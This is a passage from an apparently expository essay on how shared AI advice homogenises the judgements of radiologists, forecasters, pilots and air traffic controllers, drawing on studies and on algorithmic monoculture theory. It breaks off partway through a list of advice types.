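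The weight that is best for one pathologist is therefore not best for the group. A pathologist's own estimate is most accurate when she gives the advice a weight of *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²), or 0.74. If all ten did this, their average would typically be 4.5 points off, which is worse than with no advice. Their average is most accurate at a weight of about 0.22.

### When the average improves as well

Shared advice makes the average more accurate as long as the number of operators is below *s*²(2 − *w*)/(*wt*²), which is 8.3 at a weight of 0.5. For two pathologists, the typical error of the average falls from 7.1 points to 4.6. At that weight, the advice makes the average less accurate only in groups of nine or more, and few hospitals ask that many people about one image. Even for ten pathologists, the average improves if the system's typical error is below 5.5 points or the weight is below 0.43.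 If a single pathologist decides each case, the patient benefits because that pathologist's typical error falls from 10 points to 5.8.

The result also assumes that people's errors are independent before they see any advice. Colleagues who trained together often misjudge the same images. Suppose the pathologists' errors have a correlation of 0.25 and, as before, a typical size of 10 points. Without advice, the average of ten estimates is then typically 5.7 points off, because averaging does not cancel the error they share. Advice from a system whose errors are unrelated to theirs would reduce this to 4.1 points, so advice can correct a mistake that a whole profession makes. But if the pathologists' shared error were part of the system's 6-point error, advice would reduce the average's error only to 5.4 points.

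Real AI systems seem to share some of people's errors. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. Where one person working without advice had disagreed with the AI, they checked what a second unaided person had answered. The second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. The second person had not seen the AI's answer, so people and the AI made these errors separately, probably because the cases were hard for both.

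People also don't give all advice the same weight. When the AI contradicted their first judgement, people in these datasets adopted its answer in 34% of cases if it was right and in about 20% if it was wrong. The formulas are therefore too pessimistic, because wrong advice spreads less than right advice. The difference is modest, though, and people still rejected about two thirds of the corrections they needed.

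Love and colleagues showed that an average weight can conceal a mixture of ignoring and copying advice. This mixture leads to larger errors, for both the individual and the group, than compromising on every case. If each of the ten pathologists in the original example copied the advice on a random half of the images and ignored it on the rest, the average weight would still be 0.5. But each person's typical error would be 8.2 points rather than 5.8, and the group's average would be off by 3.9 points rather than 3.4.

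### Forecasters who became better alone and worse together

In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) found the same pattern as in the worked example when they studied Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast companies' earnings. Before making a forecast, users could open a page showing past earnings and other users' forecasts. Those who opened it relied less on their own information and made more accurate individual forecasts. But the average forecast was less accurate when more users had viewed the page.

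Users who looked might have differed from those who didn't, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with the website. For randomly chosen stocks, randomly chosen users first made a forecast without seeing this information, then saw it and could revise their forecast. In the pilot with 13 stocks, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Estimize began hiding the current average from all users in November 2015, and the average forecast became more accurate over the following year.

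The Estimize users saw one another's forecasts, so early forecasters' errors spread to later ones in the way a system's error spreads to its users. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) describes a randomised experiment on AI advice, run in November 2023. The 991 participants forecast six quantities, such as a stock index and the number of refugees reaching Europe by sea. Some could consult GPT-4-Turbo instructed to forecast well, and others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

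Both kinds of assistance made individuals more accurate, reducing their average error by 24% with the good assistant and 28% with the biased one. The results for the group's median forecast were mixed. Across all six questions, the biased assistant improved it and the good one made no clear difference. But one question, on the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large influence on the results. Without it, the errors were as follows, on a scale that makes the questions comparable:

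| | Average individual error | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased assistant | 0.47 | 0.28 |

So the biased assistant helped individuals but harmed the group, while the good assistant helped both. The formulas predict this result when only the accuracy of the advice changes. But the researchers had not planned to leave out a question, and they concluded that the experiment did not clearly show the effect on groups.

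### Radiologists who read the same images twice

Studies in medical imaging often ask several people to judge the same images with and without AI, which is the comparison needed to identify homogenisation. Most report agreement as kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, studied X-rays of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease. Seven radiologists judged 107 examinations alone and then, eight weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Agreement between pairs of radiologists rose from a mean kappa of 0.52 to 0.74. Their accuracy rose from 83.4% to 90.7%, although the tool alone reached only 74.8%. Practice may explain part of these increases, since all the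 radiologists used the tool in the second round.

The gain in accuracy came largely from fewer false alarms. Working alone, the average radiologist marked 59 fractures that did not exist, compared with 36 when using the tool. Of the 206 real fractures, the average radiologist missed 41 alone and 47 with the tool, a shift towards the tool's own 80 misses. Radiologists using the tool still missed fewer injured children's examinations as a whole, because one correctly marked fracture was enough for an examination to count as positive.

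The records of changed answers support this. In the second round, each radiologist dropped, on average, 16 fractures that they had found in the first round and the tool had missed. Each also dropped about nine fractures that the tool had marked, although the tool had marked 126 and missed only 80. The seven radiologists dropped about 114 findings that the tool had missed, but these came from only 80 fractures, so more than one radiologist must have dropped some of the same ones. Shared misses probably grew, but by an unknown amount, because Pauling and colleagues don't report how often radiologists missed the same fractures in each round.

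The clearest evidence of shared mistakes comes from Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*. Some of them work for Sonio, which makes the software. Thirteen American physicians looked for eight kinds of abnormality in 750 still images, a third of which showed one. With the software, agreement between the physicians rose from 0.26 to 0.72, on a different scale where 1 is also perfect. They found 88.5% of the abnormalities with the software and 54.2% without it, and raised fewer false alarms when they used it.

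The software was wrong in 12% of cases. The physicians followed it 70% of the time when it missed an abnormality and 76% of the time when it raised a false alarm. At that rate, any two physicians would repeat the same false alarm in at least 0.76 × 0.76, about 58%, of these cases. On their own, they had raised false alarms about 19% of the time. The images that the software got wrong may have been unusually confusing, so 19% is not an exact baseline, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The software greatly reduced the number of mistakes, but most of the physicians made many of those that remained.

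Shared advice can hardly change how much operators agree if they barely respond to it. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026), six readers scored prostate scans from 100 patients. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.584 without AI and 0.573 with it. The readers changed only 35 of their 600 scores, and the two trainees made 19 of those changes. They saw the AI's assessment immediately after recording their own, so they may have been reluctant to contradict a judgement they had just made. In an earlier study of the same software, with a break between the rounds without and with AI, kappa rose from 0.22 to 0.36. The two studies also differed in other ways, including the version of the scoring system.

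Readers in the prostate study changed few scores, and some of those changes were wrong. In 15 cases a reader lowered a suspicious score after seeing the AI's assessment, and in five of these the patient had significant cancer. Ponsiglione and colleagues describe one patient whose score three readers lowered, correctly, since the biopsy found no cancer. They do not say whether more than one reader lowered the score of the same patient with cancer, so it is unclear whether readers shared any of the five errors.

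Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, had 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first alone and then, after a month's break, with AI. Agreement (kappa) rose from 0.54 to 0.60 for junior trainees, from 0.59 to 0.62 for senior trainees and from 0.66 to 0.71 for consultants. None of the increases was statistically significant. Goh and colleagues describe them as better agreement between readers, but list the figures under the heading of agreement between radiologists and the AI. If the heading is right, the figures show only that radiologists moved slightly towards the software.

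The Singapore study also counts the cases in which a radiologist and the AI disagreed, and reports which of them was right. For junior trainees, 60% of these disagreements were cases in which the AI had found a cancer that the trainee had missed. This shows how much the trainees could have gained from following the AI more often. But the study does not separately count shared mistakes, in which the radiologist and the AI agreed on the wrong answer.

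Other studies report greater agreement without showing whether shared errors grew. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, kappa among five clinicians rose from 0.49 to 0.61 with AI. In *Quantitative Glandular Tissue Component Assessment on Breast Ultrasound* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists sorted images from 150 women into four grades by amount of glandular tissue. With AI, kappa rose from 0.355 to 0.592, and all four radiologists became more accurate. But of the 36 women who belonged in the highest grade, the AI graded 26 too low. If the radiologists followed the AI in these cases, they agreed on a wrong grade for many of these women. Across all grades, the radiologists corrected 112 gradings and changed 21 from right to wrong, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how these changes were distributed across the four grades.

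### Do language models' errors reach human forecasters?

All these readers used the same product. The decisions of people who consult different products might stay more varied, unless the products make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether products share mistakes and whether those mistakes spread to people, using questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, for probabilities on 568 questions whose answers were already known.

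All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. If all of this correlation reflects shared misjudgement, averaging the three models is only slightly better than using one, because it is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent forecasters (3/(1 + 2 × 0.77)).

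The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose one forecaster always gives a coin a 40% chance of heads and another always gives it 60%. Their errors are −0.6 and −0.4 when it lands heads, and 0.4 and 0.6 when it lands tails. The errors have a correlation of 1, even though the forecasters always disagree, because both depend on the same coin flips. Some of the 0.77 must likewise come from events that were hard to predict. Spiro compares the 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from other research, and a comparison on the same questions would be more convincing.

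To find out whether the models had influenced people, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models can both move towards the truth as evidence accumulates, so Spiro adjusted for the actual outcome. The remaining movement towards the models' answers was 0.023, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073).

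This number resembles a weight of advice for the whole community. When the models' forecast was 10 percentage points higher than the community's, the community's forecast rose by about a quarter of a point, or about 0.7 of a point at the top of the interval. The data are therefore evidence against a strong influence in this period, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the estimated one.

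The period was also so early that forecasters had had ChatGPT for only about two months, and GPT-4o, one of the models whose answers Spiro used, did not yet exist. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to them. The community forecast is a median weighted toward recent forecasts, so it might not move if only a minority copied a model.

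Spiro also found no change in the variance of the community's forecasts, but this variance is the spread of the medians across different questions. Homogenisation would reduce the spread between people on the same question. Forecasters could have moved closer together on every question without changing any of the medians.

Finally, Spiro sorted questions into five subjects, such as health and technology, and compared the models' average error in each subject with the community's. Before ChatGPT, the correlation between the two was 0.87. Afterwards it fell to −0.28, whereas it would be expected to rise if people had been absorbing the models' errors. With only five subjects, and 60 questions from the later period, this change could easily be due to chance.

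Spiro takes the earlier similarity as a sign that the models learned their biases from human writing. If so, when a forecaster checks her view with a model, the model may confirm it because it has the same bias, and a second company's model may confirm it again. Her forecast would not change, so researchers looking for forecasts that move towards the models' would miss this effect.

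## When uniform decisions are better and when they are dangerous

Long before they used AI, hospitals, airlines and grid companies used checklists, guidelines and standard procedures to try to make their staff's decisions more uniform. The argument for uniformity is that similar cases deserve similar treatment, much of the variation between professionals is random error, and predictable colleagues are easier to coordinate with.

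### Like cases and random error

Suppose two men of the same age come to an emergency department with chest pain, an hour apart. One nurse sends the first man for an immediate heart tracing, and her colleague sends the second to the waiting room. The second man has a fair complaint even if his heart turns out to be healthy, because his treatment depended on which nurse he saw. A triage program that gave both nurses the same recommendation could prevent that difference.

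But the program can compare only what is in the record. Suppose the record has each man's age, pulse and pain score, but not that a nurse saw the second man stop twice to rest on his way from the car park. The cases look alike on the screen but differ in a way that matters, so the principle of treating like cases alike doesn't justify treating the men the same.

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical". In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony points out that if two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong. Kahneman adds that judges should be interchangeable, but that their sentences vary even with the outside temperature.

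Noise differs from bias, which is the average error. The two combine as follows:

average squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose paramedics have to estimate patients' weights to choose a drug dose. Their estimates are 2 kg too low on average, with a noise of 6 kg, so the average squared error is 4 + 36 = 40. A program that is always exactly 5 kg too low scores 25. It is more accurate by this measure despite its larger bias, which is a good argument for using it. But if a dose for someone 5 kg lighter doesn't work, the program leaves every patient untreated, whereas the paramedics' varied estimates gave some patients enough.

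Where a correct answer exists, agreement and accuracy often rise together. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), six radiologists rated mammograms with and without AI. With AI, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.25 to 0.50 among junior readers but only from 0.76 to 0.79 among senior ones, and accuracy improved at every level of experience. This is consistent with the junior readers' judgements having been the noisiest.

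### When variation reflects skill

A uniform rule may also make decisions worse, depending on why professionals differ. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration, and they summarise the work in *The role of diagnostic skill* (Microeconomic Insights). X-rays were assigned to radiologists almost at random. Moving a patient from a radiologist who rarely diagnosed pneumonia (the 10th percentile) to one who often did (the 90th) would have raised the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%.

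The radiologists who diagnosed more patients with pneumonia also missed more cases, the opposite of what we would expect if all the radiologists were equally skilled. Chan and colleagues estimate that radiologists, on average, consider a missed pneumonia 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. By that weighting, diagnosing pneumonia is the better choice whenever its probability exceeds 1/(1 + 6.71), or 13%. A skilled radiologist can place most patients well above or well below that threshold, but a weaker one is unsure about many more patients, puts their probability at perhaps 15%, and sensibly diagnoses them.

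In the researchers' simulations, holding all radiologists to one diagnostic threshold reduced unnecessary diagnoses but increased missed ones, and made the overall result worse. Raising the least skilled quarter of radiologists to the 25th percentile of skill helped more than any threshold rule. The simulations depend on assumptions about how radiologists form their judgements, but the finding that radiologists who diagnose more often also miss more cases comes directly from the data.

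The finding is compatible with much of what Kahneman and Sibony say, since they also note that more competent people make less random error. But it undermines the argument that, because this variation is unwanted, everyone should follow the same rule. Software that helps weaker radiologists see more in an X-ray reduces variation by improving their judgement, whereas a protocol that only gives everyone the same cut-off removes the caution that weaker radiologists use to make up for their lack of skill.

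### Predictability and the Überlingen collision

The case for uniformity is strongest when one operator's safety depends on what another will do. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues treat mutual predictability as a requirement for coordination. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, relies on this predictability. When two aircraft are about to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

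On 1 July 2002, collision-avoidance systems gave opposite instructions to the crews of a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane over southern Germany. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the 757's crew obeyed the instruction to descend. The Tupolev's crew were instructed to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided over Überlingen. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 69 deaths on the passenger jet and two on the cargo plane.

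According to the German investigators' report, quoted by FlightGlobal, the system's design allows only one procedure, which is to follow the advice. A pilot who deviates from it, even for a good reason, makes the other crew's advice unsafe. Bypassing the pilots' judgement is the right policy here, except in rare cases such as a risk of hitting the ground.

The accident also shows that coordination requires a common rule, which can require operators to make different decisions. The problem was that both crews descended. If both had followed the system, one would have climbed and the other descended. Predictability is therefore a reason for operators to treat a system's advice in the same way, but not for a system to give them all the same advice.

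### Two readers who miss the same cancers

When one operator checks another, uniformity can remove the backup that the check provides. Suppose two radiologists read each mammogram and each misses 10% of cancers. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Now both use the same software, which reduces each radiologist's misses to 6% but gives their errors a correlation of 0.3. For two readers with the same miss rate *p* and an error correlation of *r*,

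share of cancers that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

This gives 0.0036 + 0.3 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0205, or about 2%. Among 1,000 cancers, each radiologist now misses 60 instead of 100, but the number that both miss rises from 10 to about 21. The second reader used to catch 90% of the cancers that the first had missed and now catches 66%. A clinic with only one reader per image would miss fewer cancers with the same software. With two readers, the software increases the number of cancers that both miss if the correlation is above about 0.11.

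Correlated errors also have a benefit. Suppose the same figures apply to false alarms. Two independent readers who each wrongly flag 10% of healthy women will together flag 19% of them. With the software, they will together flag about 10%, because they often flag the same women.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' Swedish experiment showed both effects. Without AI, at least one reader flagged 126 of the 379 healthy women, and neither reader flagged 61 of the 379 women with cancer. With AI, the first number fell to 57 and the second rose to 84. Each reader flagged fewer images when using AI, so some of the additional missed cancers would have occurred even if the readers' errors had not become more correlated.

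However, the starting figure of 1% is optimistic because some cases are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than independent errors would have. If two unaided radiologists' errors had a correlation of only 0.1, they would both miss 1.9% of cancers, and the software would make almost no difference to the total. The software's effect on double reading depends on how much correlation it adds between the radiologists' errors.

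An AI system can find about as many cancers as a radiologist and still lead to fewer being caught once a second reader makes the final decision. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the first reader was either a radiologist or an AI system, and a second reader made the final decision. Radiologists as first readers found 84.3% of cancers on average, and the AI found 83.6%. But second readers' final decisions caught 90.7% of cancers when a radiologist had read first and 85.2% when the AI had. The AI also raised more false alarms, which may have made second readers less willing to believe it. Alternatively, the AI may have missed more of the cancers that second readers also missed.

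*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* examined 275,900 past mammograms and found that one radiologist and an AI system, reading separately, did at least as well as two radiologists. This arrangement would reduce the reading workload by 30 to 44.8%. The radiologists had read the mammograms without the AI, so it could not have influenced them.

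### Local knowledge and unforeseen situations

Operators who all follow one system may also stop using what only they know. Suppose a program in a port town recommends which car police dispatchers should send to an emergency. An experienced dispatcher knows that the bridge opens for ships at high tide, so she sends a car that doesn't have to cross it. If she starts to follow the program every time, the police will arrive late when it picks a car that has to wait at the bridge. The program's developers will also no longer see her overrule it, so they may never think to ask her about the bridge.

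Variety can be especially valuable when nobody knows what to do. Suppose ten wards receive patients with a new infection that doesn't respond to the usual drug. If each ward decides independently and has a 10% chance of trying a drug that works, the chance that at least one ward does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten instead follow one system whose recommendation has a 20% chance of being right, each ward's chance doubles, but the chance that any ward finds a drug that works falls to 20%.

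This benefit depends on the wards comparing their results soon enough for the others to change treatment. A pilot with seconds to respond to an engine failure can't wait to see which of ten responses works, so the best advice for her is whatever gives a single attempt the highest chance of success.

### Two employers and one ranking

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models with shared parts. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a more accurate system can leave a group worse off even when nothing unexpected happens. Their main example is hiring.

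Two employers each want to hire one person, and the candidates are Amir, Beth and Carl, whose work would be worth 10, 5 and 0. Each employer can use a manager's ranking or buy an algorithm's. Both kinds of ranking are usually correct, but sometimes they underrate Amir and put Beth first, Carl second and Amir last. Each manager makes this mistake 10% of the time, independently of the other, and the algorithm makes it 3% of the time. A coin toss decides who hires first, and each employer takes the highest-ranked person still available.

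If both employers rely on their managers, Amir goes without a job only when both managers overlook him, which happens 1% of the time. If both use the algorithm, a single mistake leaves him without a job, because the first employer hires Beth and the second, using the same list, hires Carl. This happens 3% of the time, even though the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than either manager.

An employer can expect to hire someone of the following value, on average:

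| This employer uses | The other uses a manager | The other uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | 7.45 | 7.31 |
| The algorithm | 7.66 | 7.35 |

Each employer does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt it and get 7.35, although both would have got 7.45 if neither had. Their combined result is best when only one of them uses the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem requires two conditions. One is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either is better, on average, than the second candidate on the same ranking. The other is that the employer who hires second does better if the first used a less accurate ranking, which is more likely to have left a good candidate behind. The proof then runs as follows:

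1. Start with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the managers. An employer whose competitor uses it prefers to rely on a manager, because an independent ranking may reveal someone the competitor overlooked.
2. Improve the algorithm until this employer has no preference between the two. Using the algorithm now gives her the same result as using a manager against a competitor who has the algorithm.
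3. By the second condition, she would do better still with a manager if her competitor also used one. Both employers would therefore gain if neither had the algorithm.
4. Improve the algorithm very slightly. Each employer now strictly prefers it whatever the other does, but both are still worse off than they would be with managers.

According to the theorem, such an algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy. But not every shared algorithm does harm. In the example, one that overlooked Amir less than 1% of the time would be better for everyone. The losses can also be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in one case with three candidates. In another, with three employers and four candidates, each employer's result fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

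The kind of error also matters. Suppose the mistake were to put Carl first and leave Amir and Beth in order behind him. With independent managers, one of the employers would hire Carl 19% of the time, because either manager could make the mistake, compared with 3% of the time with the shared algorithm. Independent judgement helps a group find a good option that one member overlooked, but it also gives the group more chances to choose a bad one.

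Several of the theorem's assumptions come from competition for candidates and don't carry over to a control room or a hospital. Only one employer can hire Amir, so the second has to pick someone else from the list, whereas two grid dispatchers can use the same switching plan for their own networks. Each employer also chooses for its own benefit, which is why both adopt the algorithm and both end up worse off. In a hospital, management usually chooses the software and could keep one reader independent if that gave better results. The theorem also adds up the value of separate hires, while two radiologists contribute to one decision about one patient. There is still a danger that everyone overlooks the same thing, which the double-reading calculation shows without assuming any competition.

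Operators compete when they share something scarce, and uniform decisions can then send too many of them to the same place. If every airline's dispatchers receive the same route through a gap in a line of storms, the gap may become too crowded to use. Ambulance crews who all head for the hospital that had free beds ten minutes ago may find it full.

### A defence of monoculture

Manish Raghavan later co-wrote a defence of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) answers objections about exclusion, people's agency and the loss of information, and concludes that monoculture is less harmful than its critics believe.

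The best-known objection to monoculture is that it shuts the same people out everywhere. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a shared algorithm as a potential bottleneck that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. If the algorithm misses a person's talents, that person has no other route to those opportunities. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether employers share an algorithm or use different ones. Rejection by one employer doesn't mean rejection by all, because the first employer hires its favourite and the next moves down the list. They also find no general reason to expect monoculture to exclude particular social groups more often, since this depends on how the algorithms are biased.

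This reply works for intensive care beds, which are limited in number, but not for diagnosis. If a model fails to recognise an unusual stroke, no other patient receives the diagnosis instead. The patient may go to a second hospital and get the same wrong answer from the same model. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their argument relies on the limits built into hiring, and leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. The objection therefore still largely applies wherever a second opinion is supposed to protect someone.

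The objection about agency comes in two opposite forms. Monoculture might leave people unable to improve their chances, or it might encourage them to game the one algorithm that matters. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a reasonable algorithm accounts for new qualifications, and that a variety of algorithms favours people who can afford to apply to many places. They also argue that averaging several algorithms into one makes gaming harder, since a trick that works on one barely changes the average. This dispute matters little on a ward, because patients with sepsis don't try to game the algorithm. It matters more for military targeting or grid security, where an enemy who learns how to manipulate a shared system can mislead everyone who uses it.

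Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. A group with different sources can know more than any one member, as in the example with two managers. They make three replies:

- People and separately built algorithms also make correlated errors, so the alternative to monoculture is less independent than the models assume.
- Employers who can profit from noticing overlooked candidates will look for new information, which limits the damage. In one model, the result is never worse than half of the best possible.
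- A single algorithm can combine many separate estimates. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared average of all the employers' estimates gave the best results, slightly ahead of separate estimates and further ahead of one ordinary shared estimate.

The point about correlated errors applies in medicine too. Amoei and colleagues cite *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that AI also struggles with the lesions radiologists find difficult. The argument from profit is much weaker in medicine, because a hospital has little to gain commercially from finding cancers that its competitors miss. Combining separate estimates could help a great deal, but someone has to produce them first, so a ward that wanted to include its nurses' judgements would still need nurses who form their own. Hedden and Raghavan admit that collecting every hiring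 manager's opinion might defeat the purpose of an algorithm.

The objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that it leads to too little exploration. Suppose many doctors choose between two drugs and always use the one with the better record so far. If they share one record and the better drug has an unlucky start, they all abandon it and never learn of their mistake. If they form separate groups with separate records, bad luck in one group doesn't stop the others from using the better drug. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, in a model of this kind, separate groups are more likely to identify the better option over a long enough period.

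They still doubt that the problem is serious in practice, because online platforms experiment deliberately, people have different preferences, and employers can't all hire the same person. None of this reliably protects a control room, where operators rightly avoid experimenting on the live system. Clinical trials in medicine explore options deliberately and under supervision, so doctors can follow common advice without giving up the search for better treatments. Grid companies can test unusual plans in simulators, but only for the situations they think to simulate.

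Hedden and Raghavan also point out that uniformity can help safety, because a harmful pattern may be easier to trace to its cause and correct when all decisions depend on one algorithm. A single software update can fix a fault in every control room, whereas ten different systems may each have a different fault.

### Judging a particular workplace

Before giving a group of operators the same system, a manager should find out whether they check one another's work. Some of this checking is informal and not on the organisation chart, as when a nurse questions a dose that a pharmacist has already approved. If both rely on the same dosing software, the hospital loses that safeguard. Operators who work alone on separate cases don't check one another, so a system that makes each of them more accurate is usually worth having.

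Whether uniformity helps also depends on whether a correct answer exists. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports that AI assistance made pathologists more accurate, brought their answers closer together and reduced reading time by 17%. In such work, some of the disagreement that AI removes is error. But pilots weighing fuel against distance from a storm can reasonably disagree, and more uniform choices may only mean that they have adopted the priorities of the system's designers.

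Whether a system's errors fall on the same group of people can matter more than how many errors it makes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses what happens when shared training data omits a rare group. If one patient in 1,000 has an unusual form of a disease, a random set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no such patient. Every model trained on those records may then fail on these patients, however accurate it is overall. Buying a second product trained on the same data wouldn't help, but a random set of 5,000 records would have less than a 1% chance of missing the group. When errors instead come from random choices during training, comparing several models trained on the same data can catch mistakes.

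The safety of uniform decisions also depends on whether conditions change. The software in the Swedish experiment was set for ordinary screening, so its results were too reassuring for a group with far more cancer. Readers with different tools or none might have made different errors, and their disagreement would have given them a reason to question the results. Uniformity suits aircraft collision avoidance better because the task is narrow and stable, and each crew's safety depends on the other's compliance. Breast screening also has correct answers, but its second reader is there to find cancers the first one missed.

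## Designs meant to keep operators' judgement independent

A second reader who never sees the software's marks judges independently but gets no help from the software. Designers have tried several ways to help operators without making them dependent on the system. Some designs tailor the advice to each operator, so that colleagues don't all receive the same proposal. Others collect the operator's and the system's answers separately and combine them by a rule. Still others make advice harder to accept without thinking.

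### Advice in the controller's own style

If two aircraft are on course to pass closer than the minimum distance allowed, an air traffic controller can turn either of them, send it in front of or behind the other, or change its speed or height. Several of these solutions are usually safe, and controllers differ in which they prefer. Strategic conformance is how closely a system's proposed solution matches the way a particular controller solves such problems.

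*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) presents this match as a way to get controllers to accept advice, because their reluctance had thwarted several earlier attempts to automate conflict resolution. It was not meant to keep their judgement independent, but a system that adapted to each controller would also give different controllers different advice about the same two aircraft, which might keep their decisions from becoming uniform.

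A European research project called MUFASA tested the idea without building such a system. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved simulated conflicts by hand. Each conflict came up four times, with the traffic picture rotated and the waypoints renamed to disguise the repetition. When the controllers came back, they were given the same conflicts again, along with proposals from what they believed was an automated adviser, and had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one. Half of the proposals replayed the controller's own solution, and the rest replayed a colleague's solution that was different but also safe.

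Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded about a second faster to their own, although they said afterwards that they had not recognised them. Traffic mattered almost as much as the source of the solution, with controllers accepting 74.6% of advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

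The controllers rejected a quarter of the proposals that repeated their own earlier solutions. They may have distrusted anything that seemed to come from a machine, or they may not solve the same conflict the same way every time.

Inconsistency alone could explain why the MUFASA controllers rejected 25% of their own solutions and 43% of their colleagues'. Suppose a conflict has two safe solutions, and a controller chooses her usual one three times in four. A replay of one of her earlier choices matches what she would choose today 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) and differs 37.5% of the time. A colleague's solution that contrasts with the replayed one differs from her choice today 62.5% of the time. If she accepts every proposal that matches and rejects two thirds of those that differ, she will reject 25% of her own solutions and 42% of her colleagues'. But controllers who rejected some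 advice simply because it came from a machine could have produced the same figures.

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, examined both explanations with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each controller solved the same conflict four times, and how consistent they seemed depended on how the researchers described the solutions. Eleven were consistent in how they routed the aircraft they turned, with seven always sending it behind the other aircraft and four always sending it in front. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A system could therefore copy a controller's general approach and still propose a solution she would not have chosen.

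To test for distrust, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a human controller and the rest from automation. The five accepted 19 of 20 proposals, so the test could hardly have shown a difference in acceptance between the two sources. In a questionnaire they slightly preferred the supposed human adviser, and some admitted to accepting advice they disagreed with. Inconsistency is therefore a plausible cause of the rejections in MUFASA, but the role of distrust is still unclear.

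The same project only weakly supports the original finding. The nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 proposals in their own style and 12 of 18 in a contrasting style, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Personal, average and optimised advice

MAHALO, a later European project, compared personalized advice with two alternatives in simulations in Italy and Sweden. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that 36 controllers took part. The detailed results, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues), cover 34 participants, with usable data from 32.

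Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same people supervised software that handled routine traffic and proposed a change of heading when two aircraft were in conflict. The proposals were of three kinds:

- Personal advice followed the controller's own pattern. The researchers had planned to train a neural network for each person but had too little data, so they worked out the pattern from six solutions to each conflict.
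- Group-average advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions.
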